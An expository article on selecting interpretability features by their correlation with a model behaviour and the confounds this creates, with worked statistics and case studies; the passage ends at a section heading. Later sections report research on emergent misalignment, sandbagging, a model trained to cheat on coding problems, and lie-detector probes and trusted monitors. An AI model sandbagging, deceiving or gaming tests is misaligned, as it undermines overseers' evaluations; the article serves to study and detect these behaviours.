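# Selecting explanatory features by their correlation with an outcome, and the confounds this introduces

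## What does it mean to select a feature because it correlates with a behaviour?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying what happens inside it. They often begin by looking for internal features that correlate with a behaviour. A researcher collects many language model responses, marks the ones that show the behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a wrong answer, and looks for quantities inside the model that are higher on the marked responses than on the rest. There are usually far too many quantities to examine one by one, so the researcher ranks them by how strongly they correlate with the behaviour and studies the top of the list. This method is fast and often finds something of interest, but, as with any correlation, a confound may explain the link. For example, a feature may correlate with refusals only because most of the refusals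 in the data came from one model or opened with the same phrase.

Here, the *outcome* is the behaviour to be explained, scored for each response. A *candidate* is anything a researcher puts into the ranking.

### Neurons, probes and dictionary features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a list of numbers for it, called activations. In Pythia 70M, a small research model with six layers, 512 numbers per token pass from one layer to the next.

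A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and it takes one value for each token. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that activates on French text and little else, apart from occasional French names in non-French text. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, so that each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

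A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations of many neurons at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of training a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of a model that judges the sentiment of a text. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can rank that direction just as they can rank a neuron.

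Probes need labelled examples of the property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current token, which is zero for nearly all of them. A direction together with its strengths is a dictionary feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "latent" instead, to distinguish the learned direction from the concept it may or may not represent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and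 other monuments. Their largest dictionary held 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rewriting is approximate, and in these SAEs it accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Part of what drives a behaviour can therefore lie in the remainder, where no ranking of dictionary features will find it.

### From a set of responses to a shortlist

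In the usual workflow, a person or a grading model first scores each response in a set for the outcome, most often as yes or no. The researcher records every candidate feature's activation on each token and reduces these to one number per response, commonly the maximum or the mean. The choice matters because a longer response has more chances to produce a high maximum. The researcher then uses a formula to score how closely each candidate's numbers track the outcome. Finally, the researcher takes the few highest-scoring candidates and either reads the texts on which they activate most or tests the effect of changing them.

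*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) does this at scale. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as incorrect advice, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions too. The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million features and ranked them by activation difference, meaning the mean activation on one set of texts or models minus the mean on another. Here they compared OpenAI's GPT-4o after such fine-tuning with GPT-4o before it. They kept the top 1,000 features and steered the model with each in turn, adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. The researchers interpreted the ten features that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly only after steering had identified them, and named the strongest one "toxic persona".

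They also numbered each feature by its place in the original ranking. The toxic persona feature was number 10, and the other nine were between 31 and 573. A researcher who stopped after the first nine places would have found none of the ten, whereas a cut at 1,000 kept them all and still discarded more than 99.9 per cent of the dictionary. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also ranks features first and steers with them afterwards, but on smaller open models, two of which have dictionaries of about 131,000 features.

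Steering is a more direct test than ranking, but researchers rank features first because there are so many candidates. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models range from about 16,000 features to a million. Those in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for Alibaba's Qwen models, have between 32,000 and 128,000 each, but every layer has its own SAE, so the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B have more than two million features in total. To test a feature by intervention, a researcher has to generate and grade new responses with that feature altered, and repeat this for each candidate. Suppose each test uses one response to each of 44 prompts, the number over which the persona study averaged its activations in one analysis. Testing 2.1 million features would then take about 92 million responses, while testing 1,000 would take 44,000. Ranking needs no altered responses, because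 one pass over the existing texts gives the activations of all the candidates. Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much a feature contributed to an output, approximates intervention with less computation.

### The common scores

Let z be a candidate's activation on a response, and let y be 1 if the response shows the outcome and 0 if it does not. Write m₁ for the mean of z over the responses with the outcome and m₀ for the mean over those without. The activation difference is then simply

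m₁ − m₀

It depends on the candidate's scale, so a candidate with large numbers has an advantage. Cohen's d removes the scale by dividing by the typical spread within the two groups:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranks features by this score and keeps the top 100.

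Pearson correlation measures how closely z and y follow a straight line, from −1 to 1:

r = cov(z, y) / √(var(z) · var(y))

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses it with the correctness of an answer as y. When y is a yes/no outcome, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / sd(z), where p is the share of responses with the outcome and sd(z) is the standard deviation of z over all responses.

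AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at order. Draw one response with the outcome and one without, at random. AUROC is the probability that the candidate's activation is higher on the first, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(z₁ > z₀) + ½ P(z₁ = z₀)

A value of 0.5 means that the candidate separates the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

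Mutual information measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about y, whatever the shape of the relation:

I(z; y) = Σ p(z, y) · log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. Mutual information can detect a candidate that is moderately active on refusals and either silent or very strongly active elsewhere, which a correlation would miss. But it is never negative, so it does not show whether the candidate rises or falls with the outcome, and researchers have to estimate it when activations are continuous.

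A toy example with six responses and two candidates shows how two of these scores can disagree.

| Response | Refusal? | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 0 |

Candidate A averages 4 on the refusals and 1 on the other responses, an activation difference of 3. Candidate B averages 4 and 0, a difference of 4, so B ranks first by activation difference. The correlation multiplies this difference by √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 because half of the responses are refusals, and divides by the standard deviation over all six responses, which is 1.71 for A and 4.47 for B. The correlations are 3 × 0.5 / 1.71 = 0.88 for A and 4 × 0.5 / 4.47 = 0.45 for B, so A ranks first by correlation. B's large difference comes from a single response. B might be a feature for one rare kind of refusal,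 or it might have nothing to do with refusing, and six responses are too few to tell which.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that when the outcome is yes or no, a candidate's correlation, difference in means and coefficient in a one-candidate linear probe are rescalings of one another. The rescaling differs from candidate to candidate, so the scores can rank candidates differently. But they all summarise the same recorded activations and outcomes, so a researcher who suspects a spurious correlation gains little by switching from one score to another.

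Researchers often choose a selection method for its speed. When Gurnee and colleagues compared methods, a run with the difference in means took 0.29 seconds and a run with mutual information took 32 seconds. The single neurons that the two methods picked predicted about equally well on new data, with F1 scores of 0.832 and 0.831 (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found). However, both methods chose from a shortlist that the researchers had already made with the difference in means, which may explain some of the agreement.

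### Detecting, explaining and changing an outcome

Researchers use top-ranked candidate features for different purposes, and evidence that is sufficient for one purpose may be weak for another.

Detection is the least demanding use of a selected feature. A detector for toxic text has to flag toxic text it has not seen before, whatever its features represent. *Qwen-Scope* builds such a detector. For each dictionary feature, it takes the share of toxic examples that activate the feature and subtracts the share of clean examples that do. It keeps a handful of features with the largest difference and flags any text that activates at least one of them. F1 exceeded 0.90 on English text not used for selection. Correlation is enough evidence for this use, as long as the new texts resemble those used for selection. The same features, selected on English text, did worse on Arabic and Chinese, and worse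 still on Amharic.

To explain an outcome with a feature, a researcher has to show that the feature represents the concept it is labelled with and that the model uses the feature to produce the outcome. Showing that the feature predicts the outcome establishes neither. Belinkov stresses that a successful probe shows that information about a property is present in the activations, but does not show that the model relies on it. Templeton and colleagues therefore set out to show, for each feature they interpreted, that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces the relevant behaviour.

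Changing an outcome requires intervening on the candidate feature, either by steering or by ablation (removing the feature's contribution and running the rest of the model), and checking what else changes. Guo and colleagues write that in common practice "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional."

Research on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, shows that a short list of neurons can detect a behaviour well, and even control it, while giving a poor account of where the behaviour comes from. *H-Neurons* (2025) trains a linear probe to separate hallucinated answers from faithful ones, under a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, and selects the neurons whose weights remain nonzero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that these neurons predict hallucination and that suppressing them shifts accuracy by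 more than suppressing random neurons does. But its results don't support the claim that these particular neurons uniquely encode hallucination. The penalty tends to pick one representative from each cluster of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a detector built from a similar selection, provides further evidence. Where its chosen neurons beat random ones from the same layers, the advantage shrank as the sets grew, as one would expect if many neurons carry the signal.

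### Confounds and conditions

In a primary school, children with bigger shoes read better because they are older and have had more years of lessons. Age is a confound, meaning that it is associated with both shoe size and reading and makes the two correlate although neither causes the other. A condition is any grouping of the data, in this case by school year. The pooled correlation, computed over the whole school, is strong, but the within-condition correlation, computed only from differences among children in the same year, is close to zero.

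For responses from language models, the conditions include the model that wrote the text, the prompt template, the source dataset and the training run. The choice of comparison texts can also introduce a confound. Gurnee and colleagues imagine searching for a neuron that represents politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron for any political content will score as well as the one they want. If they instead compare politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that activates on any person's name will score nearly as well, because very few random tokens refer to people.

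## How does a confound reach the top of the ranking?

A candidate feature can correlate with an outcome, as shoe size does with reading, because the responses come from several conditions that differ in both the feature's activation and how often the outcome occurs. A little algebra shows how much of a pooled correlation comes from these differences.

### Splitting the pooled covariance

The numerator of a correlation is the covariance, which splits exactly into two parts. Number the conditions k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let wₖ be the share of all responses that belong to condition k, z̄ₖ the candidate's mean activation in that condition, and ȳₖ the share of its responses that show the outcome. With z̄ and ȳ as the means over all responses,

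cov(z, y) = Σ wₖ covₖ(z, y) + Σ wₖ (z̄ₖ − z̄)(ȳₖ − ȳ)

where both sums run over the conditions. To derive this, write each response's distance from the overall mean as its distance from its own condition's mean plus that condition's distance from the overall mean. Do this for z and for y, multiply, and average. The cross terms vanish because distances from a condition's own mean add up to zero.

The left-hand sum is the average covariance within conditions, which compares responses only with others from the same condition. The right-hand sum is the covariance between condition means. In the school example, each year would be one point, and this covariance would measure whether years with a larger average shoe size also have better average reading.

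With two conditions of equal size, such as two models, the covariance between means is a quarter of the product of two differences, (z̄_A − z̄_B)(ȳ_A − ȳ_B). It is zero unless the conditions differ in both activation and outcome. Each condition contributes only one point, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the means line up perfectly with the outcome rates for every candidate whose mean differs. More responses would locate the two points more precisely but would not add any points.

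### Two models and two features

Suppose models A and B each supply half of the responses, and the behaviour occurs in 80 per cent of A's responses and 20 per cent of B's. Feature f averages 1 on A's responses and 0 on B's. Within each model, it has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is unrelated to the behaviour. Feature g averages 0.5 higher on responses that show the behaviour, in both models, with a residual standard deviation of 1.

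The outcome is yes or no, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 overall. The standard deviations are therefore 0.4 and 0.5. Relative to responses without the behaviour, g averages 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in B, a difference of 0.3.

| | Feature f | Feature g |
|---|---|---|
| Average covariance inside models | 0 | 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 |
| Covariance between model means | ¼ × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15 | ¼ × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.045 |
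| Pooled covariance | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Pooled standard deviation | √(0.04 + 0.25) = 0.54 | √(1 + 0.0625) = 1.03 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.15 / (0.54 × 0.5) = 0.56 | 0.125 / (1.03 × 0.5) = 0.24 |
| Standard deviation inside a model | 0.2 | √(1 + 0.04) = 1.02 |
| Within-model correlation | 0 | 0.08 / (1.02 × 0.4) = 0.20 |

Feature f ranks first by pooled correlation but last by within-model correlation. It also ranks first by other scores. The pooled activation difference is 0.6 for f versus 0.5 for g, Cohen's d is 1.34 versus 0.5, and AUROC is about 0.80 versus 0.64 if the activations are normally distributed.

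Feature f is effectively a detector of model A. A perfect detector of A would correlate with the behaviour at 0.6, so f is already close to the highest correlation a feature can reach by detecting A alone. To overtake f, g would have to be 1.34 higher on responses with the behaviour than on those without it, instead of 0.5 higher. A dictionary may contain many features that separate one model's text from another's, and all of them have the same advantage.

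The covariance between model means is not always spurious. The difference between the models also contributes 0.045 of g's pooled covariance of 0.125, because A shows the behaviour more often and g is correlated with the behaviour. A researcher can't distinguish this contribution from f's using the model means alone.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. Feature f is a case of Yule's association paradox, a variety in which an association exists in the whole population but in none of its groups. This is typical of two variables with a common cause, such as shoe size and reading, which both depend on age.

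Feature g shows a milder variety, the amalgamation paradox, because its pooled correlation of 0.24 is higher than the 0.20 inside each model. The activation difference for g is 0.5 both in each model and in the pool. The correlation rises only because the outcome varies more when the two models are pooled, so the increase is not a sign of a problem in this case.

In the best-known variety, the association changes sign when the groups are pooled. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes a job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes on average and joined the programme more often. A feature's correlation with a behaviour can change sign in the same way. Let feature h average 1 in A and 0 in B, as f does, but let it be 0.3 lower on responses that show the behaviour,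 with a residual standard deviation of 0.2. Inside each model, h correlates with the behaviour at −0.51. The covariance inside models is −0.3 × 0.16 = −0.048 and the covariance between means is still 0.15, so the pooled correlation is +0.37. Feature h would rank above g, and a researcher would conclude that it rises with the behaviour.

According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pooled association can reverse the one within groups, or appear when there is none within groups, only if the grouping is related to both variables. If A and B showed the behaviour equally often, f would have a pooled correlation of zero, which is why some remedies balance the data.

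The encyclopedia also cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, in which the probability of a reversal was no more than 3 per cent under their sampling assumptions. But even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 320 reversals in a dictionary of 32,000 features, and sorting by pooled correlation brings the largest of them to the top.

### Chance, selection and circular analysis

A feature can also rank high by luck. Over n responses, a feature unrelated to the outcome typically shows a positive or negative correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 responses. The largest of many such correlations is much bigger. If 32,768 unrelated features varied independently and roughly normally, the highest correlation would be about 0.29 over 200 responses, which is more than the true value for g, and about 0.09 over 2,000. Luck also inflates the correlations of features that are related to the outcome,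 since the ones that reach the top tend to be those with positive errors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions shown. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained on the random network also reached nontrivial accuracy on sentences outside its training data. Correcting for chance may not remove this result, because even a random network turns different words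 into different activations. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with those from a randomised network as well as with chance.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a stricter correction to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia 70M. The method gives each feature a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the outcome. A classifier is then trained on the features and copies together, and a feature passes only if its weight exceeds its copy's by enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 per cent. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed as predictors of sentiment. A feature can fail because the sample is too small or because the classifier gave the weight to a similar feature, so the test does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters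 are noise or spurious. Methods of this kind guard against chance correlations, but f's pooled correlation is not due to chance, so f would pass given enough responses.

Correcting for the number of tests also does not lower the inflated scores. The problem gets worse when a researcher selects candidates and measures their performance on the same data, which neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated this with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgement tasks. They used all the scans to select the voxels (small volumes of brain) that differed between conditions, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and did equally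 well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels from independent data instead, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task, but only to about 75 per cent for the type of object. The object finding was therefore real but exaggerated, and the task finding was an artefact.

A simulation in the same paper shows that circular analysis can mislead even when the selected region is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to stimuli A and B and not at all to D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The region appeared to respond more strongly to A than to B in 20 of 100 runs, at the 5 per cent significance level. The researchers also found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of 134 brain-imaging papers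 published in five leading journals in 2008, though they don't think all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

The same error is easy to make with dictionary features. Enkhbayar reports 77.4 per cent accuracy for the sentiment classifier, but measured it on the sentences used to train the classifier. Testing on fresh responses removes this inflation, but it does not remove a confound if the responses come from the same conditions. On a new sample from models A and B, f would again correlate with the behaviour at about 0.56, so replicating the correlation on held-out data provides little evidence about whether a confound is present.

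### Probe weights that cancel noise

The scores so far are computed for each candidate separately. A probe combines many candidates, so the best weight for one depends on what the others contain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use a two-channel example to show how this can mislead. In an equivalent example with neurons, one neuron's activation is x₁ = s + d, where s tracks the behaviour and d depends on which model wrote the response. Another neuron's activation is x₂ = d. A probe can recover s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights would put x₂ level with x₁, although x₂ depends only on which model wrote the response.

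A classifier can even give the uninformative channel the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel correlates with the label at 0.83 and the other at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, which lets it subtract noise that the two channels share. Weights are safe to read directly only when the channels are uncorrelated with one another. This is rarely true of brain recordings, and the hallucination neurons in the previous section came in correlated clusters. Selecting neurons by their nonzero probe weights, as *H-Neurons* does, is therefore open to this error.

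Haufe and colleagues convert the weights w into what they call an activation pattern:

a = Σₓ w / var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and ŝ is the probe's output. Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the output, up to a common scale. In the example with weights 1 and 2, the pattern is proportional to 1 and 0, which identifies the informative channel. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) avoids probe weights for the same reason. It trains probes to identify which hidden states lead to a correct answer when copied into another run of the model, but builds its steering directions from the means of the two classes.

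The choice also affects ablation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that removing a single direction eliminates all linearly readable information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern. In the two-neuron example, removing the direction of the weights (1, −1) leaves both neurons with s/2 + d, so the behaviour is still readable and x₂ now carries some of it too.

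Patterns can still include confounds, however. For a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the activation difference, which contains the covariance between condition means. If d and s are correlated, as they are when one model shows the behaviour more often, x₂ also gets a nonzero entry in the pattern. Switching from weights to patterns therefore removes the noise-cancelling neurons from the ranking but may put the model detectors back.

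### Near-identical candidates

Two candidates that always take the same values have the same correlation with any outcome. If later layers of the model use only one of them, it is impossible to tell which one from the recorded activations alone, and finding out requires intervening on each. If the candidates differ on only a few responses, their order in the ranking depends on those responses and on noise.

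Two candidate features can have nearly the same activations in one dataset without representing the same thing. If almost every refusal opens with an apology, a feature for refusing and a feature for apologising will be almost equally correlated with the outcome, and either may rank first.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about ranking input features by their importance to a trained model. When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. This is because retraining can produce equally good models that rely on two collinear features in opposite orders, so a fixed ranking is wrong about one of the models. For two interchangeable features, the order flips in half of all retrainings. They propose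 averaging over many trained models and reporting ties.

The theorem does not cover rankings by correlation, because they involve no retraining. It is more relevant to rankings by probe weight, since a researcher can easily retrain a probe. Two near-identical candidates may swap places when the probe is retrained, and readers who see only the top candidate won't know that the other was nearly tied with it.

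### When condition and outcome coincide

The most extreme case of collinearity is between the condition and the outcome. The table below keeps f and g the same and changes only how often each model shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour in A / in B | f, pooled | g, pooled | g, within-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
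| 99% / 1% | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.93 | 0.24 | undefined |

As the two models' outcome rates move apart, f's pooled correlation rises and the evidence within each model shrinks. By the usual standard (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level), detecting g's within-model correlation takes about 200 responses at 80/20 and about 3,200 at 99/1. At 100/0 no number is enough, because the outcome no longer varies within either model. Every candidate's within-model covariance is then zero, its within-model correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero), and any pooled covariance comes entirely from the difference between the two models' means.

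When every response from model A shows the behaviour and no other response does, a feature that represents the behaviour and a feature that represents model A's authorship can have identical activations throughout the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit equally well, and distinguishes it from estimation error, which more data can reduce. It also violates the causal inference assumption of overlap. In Teng and Lin's job-training example, overlap means that every participant could have stayed out of the programme and every non-participant could have joined.

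It may be just as unclear which variable is the confound. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with seven records in which one attribute determines the outcome and another matches that attribute one to one, so either could define the groups. In the paper's real datasets, between 20 and 48 per cent of Simpson's paradoxes were redundant in this or a similar way. If model A always ran with one prompt template and model B with another, a researcher could not tell whether f detects the model or the template, let alone whether it detects the behaviour. The researcher would need responses from A with B's template to separate model from template, and responses in which A does not show the behaviour or B does to separate the behaviour from both.

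## What happens when the confound is which model produced the text?

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, describe a lie detector that had learned to recognise models instead of lies. To detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance, such as hiding a dangerous skill during a safety test), they trained probes on deceptive and honest text. The probes used only text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an embedding model computes to represent a text, and not the activations of the model under test.

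When the evaluation mixed text from different models, the probes caught 89 per cent of the deceptive responses (their recall). When the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, recall fell to 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 8. A detector that flags responses at random has a recall equal to its false-positive rate, the share of honest responses that it flags, so 2 per cent is about what we would expect from a probe with a low false-positive rate and no information about deception.

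The drop in recall does not by itself show what the probes had learned, because deception might be harder to detect within one model's text, or the threshold might be wrong for the new texts. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on honest text from two different models. The probes told the two apart with high accuracy, so they must have used some difference other than deception, such as wording or formatting. This test alone could not rule out that the probes detected deception as well as authorship. But if they had, they would have kept some of their recall on text from a single model, and they kept almost none.

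The researchers found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust reads another model's responses and rates how suspicious they are. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.66). A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, but so does an honest model that doesn't know the right ones.

*Same Question, Different Lies*, by the same researchers, describes an alternative called cross-context consistency, which compares a model only with itself. It puts the same question to a model in several paraphrases, computes an embedding of each answer and averages the distances between them. A model that lacks a skill tends to fail in the same way each time, whereas a model that feigns incompetence has to select a way to fail each time and often selects different ones. The method needs no training examples, so it can't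 learn which model tends to be deceptive. A model's usual style adds little to the distances because it is present in all of the model's answers. Some models may still vary their answers more than others for reasons unrelated to deception, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

Cross-context consistency detected 67 per cent of sandbagging cases at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 cases involved sandbagging, it would flag 67 of them, along with 45 of the 900 honest cases. That is better than chance, but about 40 per cent of the flags would be false.

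### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A popular way of finding features has the same confound built into it. Researchers fine-tune a model until it shows some behaviour, run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, and rank features by how much their activations differ. Using the same prompts removes differences between prompts, but only the fine-tuned version shows the behaviour. The outcome therefore coincides with which model was run, and anything else the training changed can also raise a feature's rank.

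Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave traces in its activations, even on unrelated text. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Julian Minder and others in which activation differences on the first few tokens of random text revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into that data largely removed the traces.

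A third model can separate some of these effects. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice. For any feature, with z̄ as its mean activation in each model,

z̄(bad) − z̄(original) = [z̄(good) − z̄(original)] + [z̄(bad) − z̄(good)]

The first bracket is the effect of training on medical advice at all, and the second is the added effect of the advice being bad. A feature for medical vocabulary could have a large first bracket and a second bracket of zero. Comparing the model before and after training gives only the sum of the two.

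The second bracket can still contain more than the behaviour, since bad advice may differ from good advice in length or tone. It also contains random variation between training runs, which Chen and colleagues measured. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes structured requests to other software, and repeated the training with different random seeds. For each version, they listed the 10,000 pairs of dictionary features that were most strongly active together on 500 general texts. They scored the difference between lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The fine-tuned versions were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original, but versions that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other.

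The fine-tuning had a real effect, because every fine-tuned version was farther from the original than from any other fine-tuned version. But a set of models trained lightly with reinforcement learning were no farther from the original than from one another. A researcher with only one such model could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the training.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the evidence that reruns can provide. If the original model were no different from one more rerun, it would still have up to a 1 in k + 1 chance of being the odd one out among k reruns. With four reruns, the p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1 in 5, however many prompts the researcher uses.

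### How steering narrowed down the persona features

The ranking in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* comes from a comparison of this kind. The researchers trained their SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o before any chat training, then applied it to the chat versions. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens except the system message. The final ranking used the mean increase across nine misaligned models trained on different datasets of bad advice or insecure code.

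They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest at which at most 10 per cent of responses were incoherent. They selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment at these strengths. They also subtracted each of the ten from misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment.

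Most of the ten features seem to represent a tone or a kind of text. The table gives each feature's original rank and its rank when the researchers used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the evaluation prompts.

| Feature | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
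| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature and the first three sarcasm features stayed in the top 100, so a researcher could have found them without prompts that elicit the misbehaviour. Keeping only the top 1,000 features would have excluded two of the others. Nine features ranked above the toxic persona feature but dropped out at the steering stage, and some of them may reflect other changes from the fine-tuning.

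The toxic persona feature's activation also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all the fine-tuning subjects in the comparison. The aligned group included models fine-tuned on correct advice and secure code, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain the difference. But some separation was expected, because the researchers had chosen candidate features whose activation rose in misaligned models. The misaligned models had also all learned from bad data, so the feature might track that data rather than the misalignment.

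Models trained on a mixture of good and bad data help to tell these two possibilities apart. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. The early rise may be a warning sign, as the researchers suggest, but a feature that merely tracked bad training data would also rise early. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding problems gives their interpretation more support. It also scored zero for misalignment and showed a rise in the feature, but it was more deceptive than its baseline on other tests, so the feature may have detected misbehaviour that the main evaluation missed.

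Steering provides causal evidence, which the separation between models cannot. The original GPT-4o, which had received none of the bad training, gave misaligned responses when the researchers added the toxic persona direction, and misaligned models became less misaligned when they subtracted it. Each test compares a model with itself on the same prompts, so neither the model's identity nor its training data can account for the change. Attribution on the same prompts also stays within one model, but it only estimates the effect. Steering does not show that the toxic persona feature accounts for all of the misalignment. Steering with this feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

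The researchers acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. After longer and more varied training, more features would change for reasons unrelated to any one behaviour.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a partial replication, suggests how much fine-tuning alone can contribute. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice and examined the 200 features most closely aligned with the change in activations. For each model, its author picked ten of these that seemed relevant to misalignment. The ten features rose more after training on bad data than after training on good data, but in Llama they also rose surprisingly far after training on good data. Much of their increase in Llama therefore belongs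 in the first bracket of the equation above. Ablating them still significantly reduced the rate of misaligned responses in both models, though not to zero, so features that rise partly for an irrelevant reason can still affect the behaviour.

### Features specific to the fine-tuned model

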